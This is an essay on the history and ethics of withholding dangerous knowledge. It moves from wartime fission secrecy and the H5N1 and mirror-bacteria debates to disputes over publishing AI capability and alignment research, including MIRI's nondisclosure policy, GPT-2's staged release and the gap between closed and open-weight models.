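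Weart thought that publishing the withheld graphite measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator. Germany turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) give a different account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They give absorption in millibarns, and a good moderator has low absorption. A German theorist had calculated that a carbon reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's figure for carbon was 7.5, give or take 1, while the Columbia figure was 3.0, close to the modern value of about 3.2. Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. He also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters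 neutrons, but Fermi did too, and was probably lucky to get a nearly correct answer.

Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, detected the boron within a few months. The German army knew about the boron when it ruled out graphite in February 1942, but believed that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the raw material for the purest graphite, in January 1940, and its steelmakers were badly short of coke of any kind. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

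Park and colleagues do not discuss the decision to keep Fermi's figure secret, but their account suggests that the figure would have been of limited use to Germany. Bothe would have learned from it that carbon itself was suitable and that his samples were at fault, which might have started a search for better graphite a year earlier. But Germany would still have lacked the coke to make it. Grace similarly thinks that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

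German physicists may also have held back what they knew. An article from the Federation of American Scientists credits them with a quiet consensus to play down the bomb so that they would not have to give Hitler one. But British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Their conversation showed how little they understood about nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much of their silence was restraint.

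The next leak, in America, was unintentional. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new element, later called plutonium, that would undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had in mind without realizing it was relevant to fission.

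Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already organising a better system. He persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee passed the harmless ones, showed the sensitive ones only to a few people, and promised to publish those later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he worked through the editors and so didn't need every laboratory to agree, and partly because France was falling to Germany. The system lasted. Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the team that discovered plutonium submitted its findings to the *Physical Review*, and the details came out only after the war.

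Complete censorship left a gap that a specialist could notice. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, who had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics. He inferred that there was a secret project. A suspicious citizen of dath ilan might reason the same way from the silence about thinking machines. Flerov wrote to Stalin that April. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet project for The New York Review of Books in 1995 and was not sure that the letter alone would have made a difference. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

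Stalin had better evidence in any case, because Soviet intelligence had obtained a British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet researchers had first learned from a 1940 *New York Times* article how far the American and German work had advanced. Szilard's friends had concentrated on keeping results out of scientific journals, but newspapers had been writing about uranium explosions since early 1939.

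### The Manhattan Project's own citizens

Once the United States began to build the bomb, the army took over the secrecy and extended it to the project's own workers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, allowed people to know only what their jobs required. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels kept needles within set limits without knowing that they were separating uranium. Most workers learned the project's purpose on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

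Congress paid for the atomic bomb project largely without knowing what it was. The War Department hid the money in its budget, and officials waited until 1944 to brief a handful of congressional leaders. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator, was investigating waste in war contracts, and he agreed when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave one of the project's large plants alone. Truman received no briefing on the bomb as vice-president and learned what it was only after Roosevelt died in April 1945, about three years after Stalin learned of the Western bomb effort.

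The concealment worked much better against Americans than against the Soviet Union. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information to Moscow from inside the project, including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb (Holloway, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, 1996). Fuchs gave a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but according to Peierls's review, Soviet scientists had to check everything because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. The hydrogen bomb ideas did not work, and Soviet physicists spent years on them before abandoning them in 1954.

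Ordinary Americans could also learn from press leaks that a secret project existed, though not what it was. Wellerstein has drawn attention to leaks such as a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press*, which described a closed town in New Mexico where J. Robert Oppenheimer was directing secret work.

Even people who knew about the bomb could lack facts they needed. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not succeed, but they seem to have made no great effort to tell their colleagues in America. In the spring of 1945, Szilard took his arguments about the bomb to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Byrnes refused to show Szilard's memorandum to Truman.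 Szilard then circulated a petition inside the project because secrecy kept him from appealing to anyone outside it.

### Franck, Smyth and restricted data

Some of the scientists in Chicago thought the secrecy was about to do lasting harm. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, advised the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Its members, who included Szilard, proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of other nations on a desert or a barren island. They expected that the Soviet Union could repeat the American work within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide it. They thought only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race, and that other countries would be unlikely to trust a government that had prepared such a weapon in secret and used it by surprise.

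Four of the project's senior scientists, including Fermi, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government kept the Franck Report secret until 1946. We can't know whether a warning would have produced an agreement, since Stalin had his own reasons to want a bomb. The committee was right about the timetable, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

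Six days after Hiroshima, the army released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, an official history of the project. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it at Groves's request. It covered the project's physics and organisation in some detail but left out most of the engineering of the bomb. Groves wanted to inform the public and to set a clear limit for the thousands of people who now wished to talk. They could discuss what Smyth had published and nothing more.

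It was hard to decide what to withhold. A reader of the report could learn which methods of producing bomb material had worked and avoid wasting years on others. Peierls thought it helped Soviet scientists choose among the possibilities. For a later edition, the army removed a sentence about a problem in running reactors. The Soviet translators compared the two versions and noticed the deletion, which pointed them to something important.

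Other scientists disclosed more. On 18 October 1945 the physicist Marcus Oliphant told an audience in Birmingham that it was now possible to make a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan, and *The Times* of London reported it the next day. Physics Today (1996) describes this as news that could only unnerve the directors of the Soviet project. Oliphant had given them no design, but he had told them that there was a more powerful bomb to look for.

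In 1946 Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent through the Atomic Energy Act. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. This data was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would be safe. Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document. Wellerstein explains in *Restricted Data* (2021), his history of American nuclear secrecy, that under the Act an idea about bombs could be secret as soon as someone had it, even a private citizen who had never seen a classified document. Many of the project's scientists objected that there was no lasting secret to protect, because physicists in other countries would discover the same facts.

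The rule faced its best-known test in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and wanted to publish, arguing that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The government obtained a court order to stop it, then dropped the case after other people published similar material. Bostrom and colleagues consider this a possible case of the unilateralist's curse. Four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and all had kept it secret for years before a few journalists decided it should be published.

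### The bird flu papers

By 2011 two biologists, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people in flu studies. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

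The board wanted to disclose that the result was possible and dangerous but withhold the method. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September, so people knew it was possible before the board gave its advice. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary sixty-day pause in this kind of work, which lasted about a year.

The board reversed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members also heard that health officials could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a practical way to give the missing details to everyone with a good reason to see them and no one else. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials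 had arranged the meeting to favour publication. The papers appeared in May and June, so the method stayed out of print for about half a year after the board's first advice.

No known outbreak has come from either paper, but that doesn't prove the board was right, since a small added risk could easily produce no outbreak in fourteen years. The board considered what to withhold only after Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and written their papers.

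### Warning about mirror life

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists tried to act much earlier, warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form for each basic kind. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to feed on it.

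Nobody could make such an organism, and the group thought it was at least a decade away. Some members had hoped to work towards one but changed their minds. The group asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. It did not ask for a halt to work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. With the article, the group released a technical report of about 300 pages on whether mirror bacteria were feasible and what harm they might do.

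The scientists who warned about mirror life had reasons to publish that Szilard lacked. Biologists had discussed mirror life in print for years, so silence would not have hidden the possibility. Building it would take years of difficult research and a lot of money, which gave funders a chance to refuse. The people most likely to build it were also scientists who did not want a catastrophe and might stop once they understood the danger, whereas Szilard was worried about a hostile government that might welcome the news.

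The warning still carries an attention hazard, because it tells a malicious reader that mirror bacteria might be a weapon. The group was betting that the warning would deter more people than it attracted in the years before such a reader could act. That bet won't face a real test until somebody is close to being able to build the bacteria.

### Which secrets lasted

The hardest thing to hide was that something dangerous was possible. Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons about six weeks after Szilard's letter, and Oliphant announced that a larger bomb was possible about ten weeks after Hiroshima. Such a possibility can be stated in one sentence, and several groups may discover it at the same time. Revealing it usually revealed the danger too, since anyone who heard that uranium might explode could see why that was alarming.

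Methods stayed hidden for longer. Fermi's carbon measurement stayed secret through the war, and the public did not learn how a hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s. But secrecy was much less effective against a government with good physicists. The Soviet Union tested its own version of the American hydrogen bomb design in 1955, and Holloway reports that the Soviets had reached the idea behind the design without getting a workable one from Fuchs.

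The American government was most successful at hiding its own conduct from its own people. Groves kept more than 100,000 workers and nearly all of Congress from knowing what they were building or paying for, while Soviet intelligence was reading about the project. That secrecy lasted about three years, until the government chose to end it. The Keepers hide a possibility from the whole public for generations, which nobody in these cases did.

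This evidence is biased because historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out. If a physicist in 1936 discovered something dangerous, told nobody and burned his notes, he would not appear in Weart's article or Wellerstein's book. The known cases therefore make secrecy look less successful than it may have been. They are a better guide to secrets that many people held, since a large group is more likely to leave papers and letters or to include someone willing to talk.

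## Disputes over publishing ways to build more capable AI, 2017 to 2026

AI research has never had anything like Gregory Breit's committee, which controlled what American physicists could print about fission. In the mid-2010s, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Their employers had a selfish reason to allow it, because talented young researchers wanted to make a name for themselves and preferred companies that let them publish.

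In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that sharing AI research was good for the world in the short run, because it lets more people use existing code and algorithms at almost no extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, companies that can't keep an idea to themselves may invest less in finding new ones, though they also waste less effort duplicating each other's work. His best guess was that one laboratory becoming more open would speed up progress a little, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

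Bostrom used "the long run" to mean the time when somebody builds AI at or above the human level. For that period, he worried less about the speed of research than about the gap between the leading project and the rest. If everybody has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them stay near the front. He imagined that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A team with a long lead can take that time, but a team with rivals close behind would lose its lead, and perhaps any influence over what happens next. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI a hundred times slower. With many teams near the front, at least one is likely to go ahead without safeguards, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

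In the long run, openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from AGI for itself, which was one of Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear a concentration of power over AGI. Openness also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Bostrom suggested that this outside scrutiny might help safety research more than capability research, because a team soon finds out whether its system works but can fool itself for much longer about whether it is safe.

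He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He thought laboratories should share safety techniques, provided this doesn't give away too much else, and should generally be open about their goals and how they are governed. Openness about what their systems can do helps society prepare but may intensify the race. For algorithms and code, he saw a case for publishing early and closing later, because anything published long before AGI would have spread anyway. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share AGI, and that promise was one of the best reasons for being open. It would also have to recognise when to close.

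### What Yudkowsky asked of an AGI project

Yudkowsky wanted much stricter secrecy. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. Two of its six requirements concern secrecy. The project must be able to keep its ideas within a trustworthy group, and it must stop outsiders from stealing them. Three more require that the people who control the project be trustworthy, be committed to the common good, and understand how hard alignment is. The last is that the project have enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals.

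Yudkowsky graded performance on each requirement. A project makes a token effort at keeping its ideas secret if researchers can get away with not publishing, while colleagues keep telling them someone else will publish something similar in six months. In an adequate project, everyone agrees on the need for secrecy and information goes only to those who need it, much as in General Groves's Manhattan Project. On theft, a token effort means strangers can't wander through the building, and the next grade up means the code is safe from your little brother. In an adequate project, even a major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff would go through something like a security clearance, and the AI would run on computers cut off from outside networks, with guards in the server room.

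He was this strict because he expected the leading project to have an AGI for a year or more before it could align it well enough to perform even one limited task, stopping others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world immediately. A leak of ideas alone would also be disastrous. He guessed that a rival with the key insights could build an unaligned AGI with a tenth of the labour.

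Secrecy on this scale leaves outsiders dependent on the people in charge. Yudkowsky wanted every board member to understand the danger, and to accept that the technical leaders might have a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone, which would let staff overrule the people with legal control. He also said that people who don't understand alignment deeply have trouble recognising who does, and that in practice a new project would have to rely on trusting him or Nate Soares. An outsider who took this advice would be relying on Yudkowsky's own judgment that he was fit to keep the secrets.

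His highest grade for resources, which he labelled "unrealistic", describes a single worldwide project with far more computing power and talent than anyone else, and ten or more extra years to get alignment right. This is close to dath ilan's hidden laboratory. He told readers not to attempt it on Earth, because whoever ended up controlling it would probably be untrustworthy and the attempt would only create a more dangerous competitor.

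### MIRI stops publishing by default

A year later, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, posted that November under Soares's name, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI had recently begun researching alternatives to gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting an AI system's numbers. It wanted a foundation that people could understand and align from the start. It described its aim as "deconfusion", or being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

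MIRI worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell beforehand whether it would. In its announcement, MIRI compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread a discovery like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might bring AGI closer in a way that nobody would recognise for years.

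MIRI responded to this uncertainty by keeping its results secret by default and making exceptions. This way, it didn't have to identify dangerous results in advance, but it was bound to hide many harmless ones.

MIRI had other reasons for keeping its research private. Some of its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might help capability work, and reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew that nothing would leave it. MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little by not seeing its work yet. Michael Faraday recorded his electrical experiments in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into a few equations. MIRI thought its own ideas were still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that explaining them would take time away from improving them.

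This comparison somewhat weakens the case for secrecy based on danger. If nobody outside MIRI could use its half-formed ideas, they weren't likely to help anyone build AGI soon either. The two reasons for secrecy are consistent only if the ideas were useless at first and might become dangerous later, which is roughly what MIRI believed.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make recruiting and fundraising harder and prevent scientists elsewhere from correcting MIRI's mistakes or building on its results. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post sharing the announcement, Ben Pace wrote that closing research by default was a very bad way to build a field. MIRI had already said that field-building was no longer its aim.

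MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) said that its secret research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in the theory, the way they had pursued it, or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI's other research was also mostly closed by default, and it warned readers that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Some donors funded work they couldn't see, including the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.38 million that year. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities, after becoming more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time.

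Secrecy made the failure less useful to other researchers. When a team publishes an approach that didn't work, others can avoid it or find the error, but here they knew the approach only in outline. The failure itself doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since most ambitious research fails.

### Could anyone check?

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the formal policy. Taylor (2021) recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it was secret. They could instead describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

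Taylor also wanted to publish an estimate of when AGI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about timing would bring AGI sooner. An estimate doesn't explain how to build AGI, so this objection went well beyond protecting a method. The worry was an attention hazard, which could apply to almost anything said about AGI. Taylor objected that people can't speak freely if they aren't free to discuss the limits on their speech.

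Her former employer replied in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a LessWrong discussion of a later post of hers. He wrote that many of her claims in both posts seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and described a barrier to communication between them dating from the end of her time at MIRI.

Taylor and others complained that nobody outside MIRI could check its work. An organisation that has discovered nothing can also claim that its discoveries are too dangerous to publish. One defender on LessWrong accepted this, but thought that some ideas really might lead to a world-ending machine and that somebody ought to be able to study them. The defender suggested treating such researchers like tenured professors. Donors could support them because of their earlier public work, but nobody else should defer to opinions based on work they couldn't see.

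This would have worked reasonably well for paying MIRI's salaries, but it works less well when researchers also want to influence what other people do, as MIRI's did. Someone who says that AGI is close and that part of the reason is secret is asking others to defer to them, which the proposal rules out.

The same discussion covered ways to prove that a secret exists without revealing it. Researchers could demonstrate what the secret lets them do, or show it to a third party who would report only whether it was real. A demonstration would have been difficult for MIRI, which admitted that its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments and only weakly on anything it could show working. A third party was more realistic, but both MIRI and its critics would have had to trust them.

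Defenders also pointed out that MIRI had been cautious when it clearly did have results. It reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then published it. They added that a secrecy policy has to be in place before anyone has a dangerous idea, because by the time a researcher realises that an idea is dangerous, colleagues may have been discussing it for weeks.

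In 2023 a researcher who had worked on a later project with Soares estimated a similar risk. The team had worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers, and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capability work. Looking back, the researcher thought there was a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful enough to matter. Assuming it was, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if its members talked to lots of people but didn't publish. The overall risk was therefore about 2% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. He concluded that the team should have shared more.

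At the time he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which triples both figures. The case for secrecy thus depended on an estimate that one well-informed person later changed by a factor of three. He also admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance. Soares replied that he had never been confident that any particular idea of his would work, and only thought it possible that he had some that could speed up capabilities.

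### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text a user gave it. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model at once, but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the next nine months.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
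|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), an OpenAI report by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, took the credibility scores from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. The largest model scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made it easier to argue that its release would add little risk.

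OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. For example, if the detector also misidentified 5% of human writing, and 100 of 10,000 texts came from GPT-2, it would correctly flag 95 texts and wrongly flag 495. About five in six of the flagged texts would have been written by people.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it had found people discussing it online. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Supporters of the staged release could explain the lack of evidence by saying that the delay had given people time to prepare, and critics by saying that the danger had been exaggerated. Skilled spammers or propagandists might also have used the model without being noticed.

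By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They estimated that it took about $50,000 worth of computing. Because the general method was already public, OpenAI could cause only a modest delay by withholding its model, and publishing it would mostly save other people money and effort.

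Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also made a copy and announced in June that he would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He had come to think that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but that researchers should get into the habit of withholding models before they built a dangerous one. His copy was weaker than the original. The staged release probably makes most sense as practice of this kind, and it partly succeeded as practice. Leahy cooperated although nobody could have forced him to, but Gokaslan and Cohen did not, and one release was enough to make a model of that size public.

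### When publication helps the defender

Much of the argument about GPT-2 involved comparisons with computer security, where many experts favour publishing software flaws. Oxford researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned the comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it.

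In their view, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have found the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings more people to work on a solution, but only if a solution exists and defenders can put it in place widely and cheaply.

When someone finds a flaw that lets intruders into an email program, criminals may already know about it, since they search for such flaws for a living. The company that makes the program can usually write a repair within weeks and send it to most users automatically. The finder can also tell the company first and publish after an agreed delay. Publication still helps attackers against users who don't update, but it tends to help defenders more.

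A new training method that halves the cost of building a powerful model is very different. Anyone with enough computers can use it, and even builders who mean no harm might cause a catastrophe through carelessness. No company can send out a repair. The closest equivalent would be a reliable way to align whatever people build with the method, which could take many years to find. Warning the affected people before publication doesn't work either, because everyone is affected.

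Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume that publication helps defenders more than attackers, even though it often does for software flaws. But withholding a method achieves very little if five other laboratories are a month away from it, and it keeps safety researchers at universities from studying the method. The framework turns a dispute about principles into several factual questions. One of the most important is how soon rivals would find the method themselves, which is also one of the hardest for an outsider to answer.

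### Conjecture and the argument over interpretability

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released language models for anyone to use, and then Conjecture, a company in London that works on alignment. In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy, which sorted information into secret, private and public. Secret information was for named people only, while private information could circulate within a wider trusted group.

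Conjecture explained why its own staff needed to share information. Without sharing, they wouldn't know where to aim their research, managers couldn't tell whether people were doing anything useful, and two teams might unknowingly work on the same problem. It estimated that 99% of ideas are "brain food" rather than solutions, and are useful only if other people hear them. Some leaks would also do far more damage than others, and it is usually unclear beforehand which ones.

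MIRI had faced the same uncertainty and drawn a stricter conclusion. If most ideas are valuable only when shared, keeping everything secret loses much of their value, but secrecy may still be justified if one leak in a thousand could be disastrous. Conjecture tried to limit this loss by deciding who needed to know each piece of information. It published its rules, so outsiders could at least criticise them without seeing the secrets.

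The dispute in 2023 was about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained AI system. Interpretability might reveal a system's unintended goals, so it looks like the kind of safety research that Bostrom wanted laboratories to share. But it might also help engineers build a better system.

In April 2023, Soares supported interpretability research but argued that if researchers came to understand AI systems well enough to advance their capabilities significantly, they should stop doing the work in public. In one small case, published research on how models work had already directly helped a team design a new one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year, a team led from Stanford was designing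 an alternative to the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The team used a test based on induction heads to find out what earlier alternatives lacked, then built a new component to supply it.

Supporters of publishing interpretability research argue that people understand very little about how AI systems work. A small field that hides its results will repeat its mistakes, and a company that wrongly believes it can read its AI's goals may be worse off than one that knows it can't. Every developer needs interpretability tools, including those whom a circle of trusted researchers would leave out. Engineers have also made most of their progress through more computing power, more data, and trial and error, without much of that understanding. On this view, interpretability would improve capabilities a little and safety a great deal.

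Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), argued that whether to publish depends on the particular result. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. In May of that year, Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, argued that whether a result does more good than harm depends on what other research it will later be combined with, so no one can judge this from the result alone.

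Much interpretability research has remained public. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published major results since then and released tools for others to use. Nobody has clearly shown that this sped up AGI, but such evidence would be hard to find, because a company that got a valuable idea from an interpretability paper would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about it.

### Secrecy as ordinary business

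By 2023 the largest developers were withholding research anyway. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

Google DeepMind later restricted publication too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that the company could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The company was especially reluctant to release innovations that rivals could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look bad. One researcher could not imagine it publishing the transformer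 today, a design that Google made public in 2017 and that OpenAI used to build GPT-2 and its successors.

A company that keeps a method secret only for profit still keeps it from careless developers. But commercial secrecy protects what is valuable to the company, which may not be what is dangerous. Former staff told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the former staff were right, DeepMind withheld research that would have helped make an AI system safer.

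In late 2026, the leading American companies publish long safety reports on their new models but still say little about how they trained them.

### What a four-month lag can tell us

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives one estimate of how much time this secrecy gains. Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In late 2024, using different measures, it had estimated a gap of about a year.

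An earlier case fits the newer figure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret, but other developers now knew that the approach worked. A little over four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model with similar abilities, along with a paper explaining how to train one.

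But the lag measures how soon others release an equally good model, and that depends on other things besides secrecy, such as computing power. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American export controls limit those companies' access to advanced chips. A company that knew every detail of a rival's method might still need months to obtain the computers and train the model, and to that extent the lag is longer than secrecy alone would make it.

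Developers can also copy a stronger model by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusations are true, these companies could acquire some of a model's abilities without learning how its makers had trained it. So when a competitor catches up quickly, that doesn't prove that the method leaked or that the competitor rediscovered it.

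Measuring the lag from a model's release is misleading too. Suppose a company discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in November. The measured lag is four months, although the company had a ten-month head start. If the open-weight developer found the method independently in February and spent the rest of the time waiting for chips, secrecy kept the method from it for only one month. If it learned what it needed by copying the released model, secrecy worked until the company put the model on sale in July.

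With those reservations, four months is shorter than the lead advocates of secrecy said they needed. Yudkowsky wanted at least a year, and Bostrom's example called for six months of safety work on a finished system. A company that released its best model and then paused for six months could expect an open-weight equivalent before the pause ended, and closed rivals might catch up sooner. It might keep its lead longer by not releasing the model, since competitors would have nothing to copy and might not know what was possible, but the public wouldn't know what was possible either.

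## Whether to warn the public about AI catastrophe, 2010 to 2026

In July 2010 Yudkowsky tried to suppress an idea about AI and made it famous. A LessWrong user called Roko had posted a thought experiment about a superintelligence that people might build to carry out humanity's wishes. Roko reasoned that such a machine would want people to have done more to create it, and so might punish anyone who had known it was possible and hadn't given what they could. The threat could influence only people who had thought of it, so reading the post was supposed to put the reader in danger. Roko offered this as a reason not to build that kind of machine.

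Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The wiki entry *Roko's Basilisk*, named after the idea's nickname, explains that the threat is weak because, once the machine exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use resources and gain it nothing. Other LessWrong users had promptly rejected the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that harmed its readers had immediately posted it on the public internet. He said his anger didn't mean he thought Roko was right.

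The ban stopped people who knew the argument from correcting misunderstandings of it. Outsiders pieced the argument together from fragments, and some presented it as a way to frighten people into donating to AI research, the opposite of Roko's point. Mistakes still circulate, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* credits Yudkowsky with a sentence Roko wrote about a colleague's nightmares. The affair also made later warnings about AI less credible. In 2022 one of Yudkowsky's readers reported that his own brother had decided not to worry about AGI, partly because of the basilisk.

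Deletions that work go unnoticed, so one famous failure doesn't show that deletion always backfires. Moderators of a large technology forum on Reddit used a program to remove posts about Tesla for months before users noticed. Yudkowsky drew attention to Roko's post by shouting at him in public before deleting it. The post was also unusual because the supposed danger was to the reader. LessWrong's members were already discussing superintelligence and how it might kill everybody, and they continued to during the ban.

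### Did the warnings create the companies?

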